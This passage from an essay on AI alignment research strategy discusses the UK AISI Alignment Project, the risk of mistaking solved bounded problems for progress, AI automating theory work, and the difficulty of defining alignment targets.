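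The bounded problem sounds like the original and has a solution, so people are tempted to report that solution as progress on the original. Kirk made the same complaint in 2008, but the stakes are higher now. Asking separately whether an answer would change what developers do is meant to catch this mistake, but experts are most likely to disagree on that question.

Effort can drift this way even if nobody fools themselves. UK AISI observes that when researchers can't tell which problems are most critical, they concentrate on those that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter more to the whole. Its safety case sketches are supposed to correct this by showing where each problem fits. A fund that invites outsiders to choose from a list partly works against this correction, because the best-specified problems are the easiest to apply for.

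According to Reed's summary of an interview with Irving, theory is unusually easy to automate because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. Irving also values negative results, because proof of a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down or abandoning an unsafe training method. By automating theory, AI may quickly solve a list of posed problems, including some that would have occupied funded researchers for years. But Resolution thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems are worth proving.

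Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher and another adviser to the Alignment Project, says on the UK AISI project page that the goals of alignment may be simple to state but that making them concrete still needs a great deal of research. That research is hard to hand to outsiders. Winer calls "aligned to what?" the most neglected part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) agenda, and explains that progress on it requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of alignment in general. Few people have both, and Winer hopes to learn enough to start on it seriously.
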